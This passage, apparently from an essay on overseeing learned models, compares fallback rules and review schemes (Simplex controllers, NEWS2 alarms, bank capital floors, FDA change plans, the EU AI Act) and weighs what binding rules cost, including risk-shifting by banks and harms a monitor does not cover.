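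This approach requires a fallback that is safe from every state the system can enter. A cart can stop, but an aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying, and there may be no safe way to interrupt a course of treatment. A ward could use NEWS2 as a partial fallback by calling the critical care team whenever the score reached 7, regardless of the learned model's output. This would prevent the model from suppressing those alarms, but it would also bring back the extra false alarms that the hospital had hoped to avoid.

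### What decides the amount of scrutiny

| Scheme | What the model does | What limits it | What leads to more checking or a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Estimates risk weights | Output floor and leverage ratio | A modelled total below a minimum |
| US model risk guidance | Any quantitative task in its scope | The bank's own controls | Importance and complexity |
| FDA change plans | Diagnoses, warns or recommends | Listed changes and fixed pass marks | A new use or an unplanned change |
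| EU AI Act | High-risk tasks such as credit scoring | Human override and planned changes | Type of use and substantial modification |
| Simplex | Controls a machine | A verified fallback | Approach to a state with no recovery |

Across these schemes, scrutiny depends mostly on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the system or its use has changed. An overseer can judge these before outcomes arrive, which is a practical advantage over bias and variance. The FDA's pass marks also deal with variance indirectly, because a retrained version that happens to be poor should fail the tests, even though nobody has measured how much the versions differ.

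Basing checks on a device's use and consequences can waste effort, because two devices that match on both may get the same checks even if one gives much the same results after every retraining and the other doesn't. The manufacturer could retrain each device a few times before the first approval and plan more frequent checks for the less stable one. Haldane proposed something similar for banks, with regular tests of their models on identical portfolios and closer supervision of banks whose results are far from the rest.

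### What the rules cost

When a rule overrides a good model, the overseer loses the model's accuracy. In the capital example, the bank's modelled risk-weighted total of $26 billion may be correct. The floor would then make the bank hold 70% more capital than it needs, and borrowers would bear some of the cost. The prescribed weights can also favour large banks over small ones. Haldane found that some large banks' models gave mortgages a weight as low as 5%, while a bank on the standardised approach had to hold at least nine times as much capital against the same loan. An output floor narrows that gap, but he pointed out that a floor at 100% of the standardised total would remove the incentive to use models at all.

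A binding rule also changes behaviour. Suppose the same bank replaces its company loans with riskier ones at higher interest, and its models raise the loans' risk weight from 50% to 90%. The models' total rises from $26 billion to $42 billion, still below the floor of $44.2 billion. If the standardised weight stays at 100%, the bank can take much more risk without needing more capital.

Economists call this risk-shifting, and banks have done it before. The first Basel agreement required no capital against promises to lend for less than a year, so banks offered credit lines of 364 days. Haldane accepted that such episodes had happened but doubted that simple rules were the main cause. He cited a study of about 100 American banking companies after regulators introduced a leverage ratio in 1981. Their average risk rose, but no more at the companies the ratio constrained than at the others. He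 also argued that complicated rules have more loopholes, as research on tax avoidance suggests. Haldane was campaigning for simpler rules at the time, and a study of one change in the 1980s is weak evidence about how banks would respond now.

Rules can also fail in conditions their designers did not foresee. If the corridor floor is wet and the cart can brake only half as hard, switching at 4.25 metres leads to a collision at about 0.9 metres a second, even if the cart keeps a steady speed during the delay. The early Basel rules made a comparable assumption by giving the government debt of OECD countries a risk weight of zero, and banks bought a great deal of it. A rule may also cover only one kind of harm. The cart's monitor would do nothing if the learned controller parked the cart across a fire exit or delivered the wrong drug.

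An overseer can learn something about these drawbacks by recording each time the rule overrides the model and what happened next. If the cart stops 30 times per trip and nobody would have been in its path at 29 of those stops, the switching distance is probably too long. But the fire exit case would never appear in that record, so someone also has to review the incidents in which the rule did nothing.
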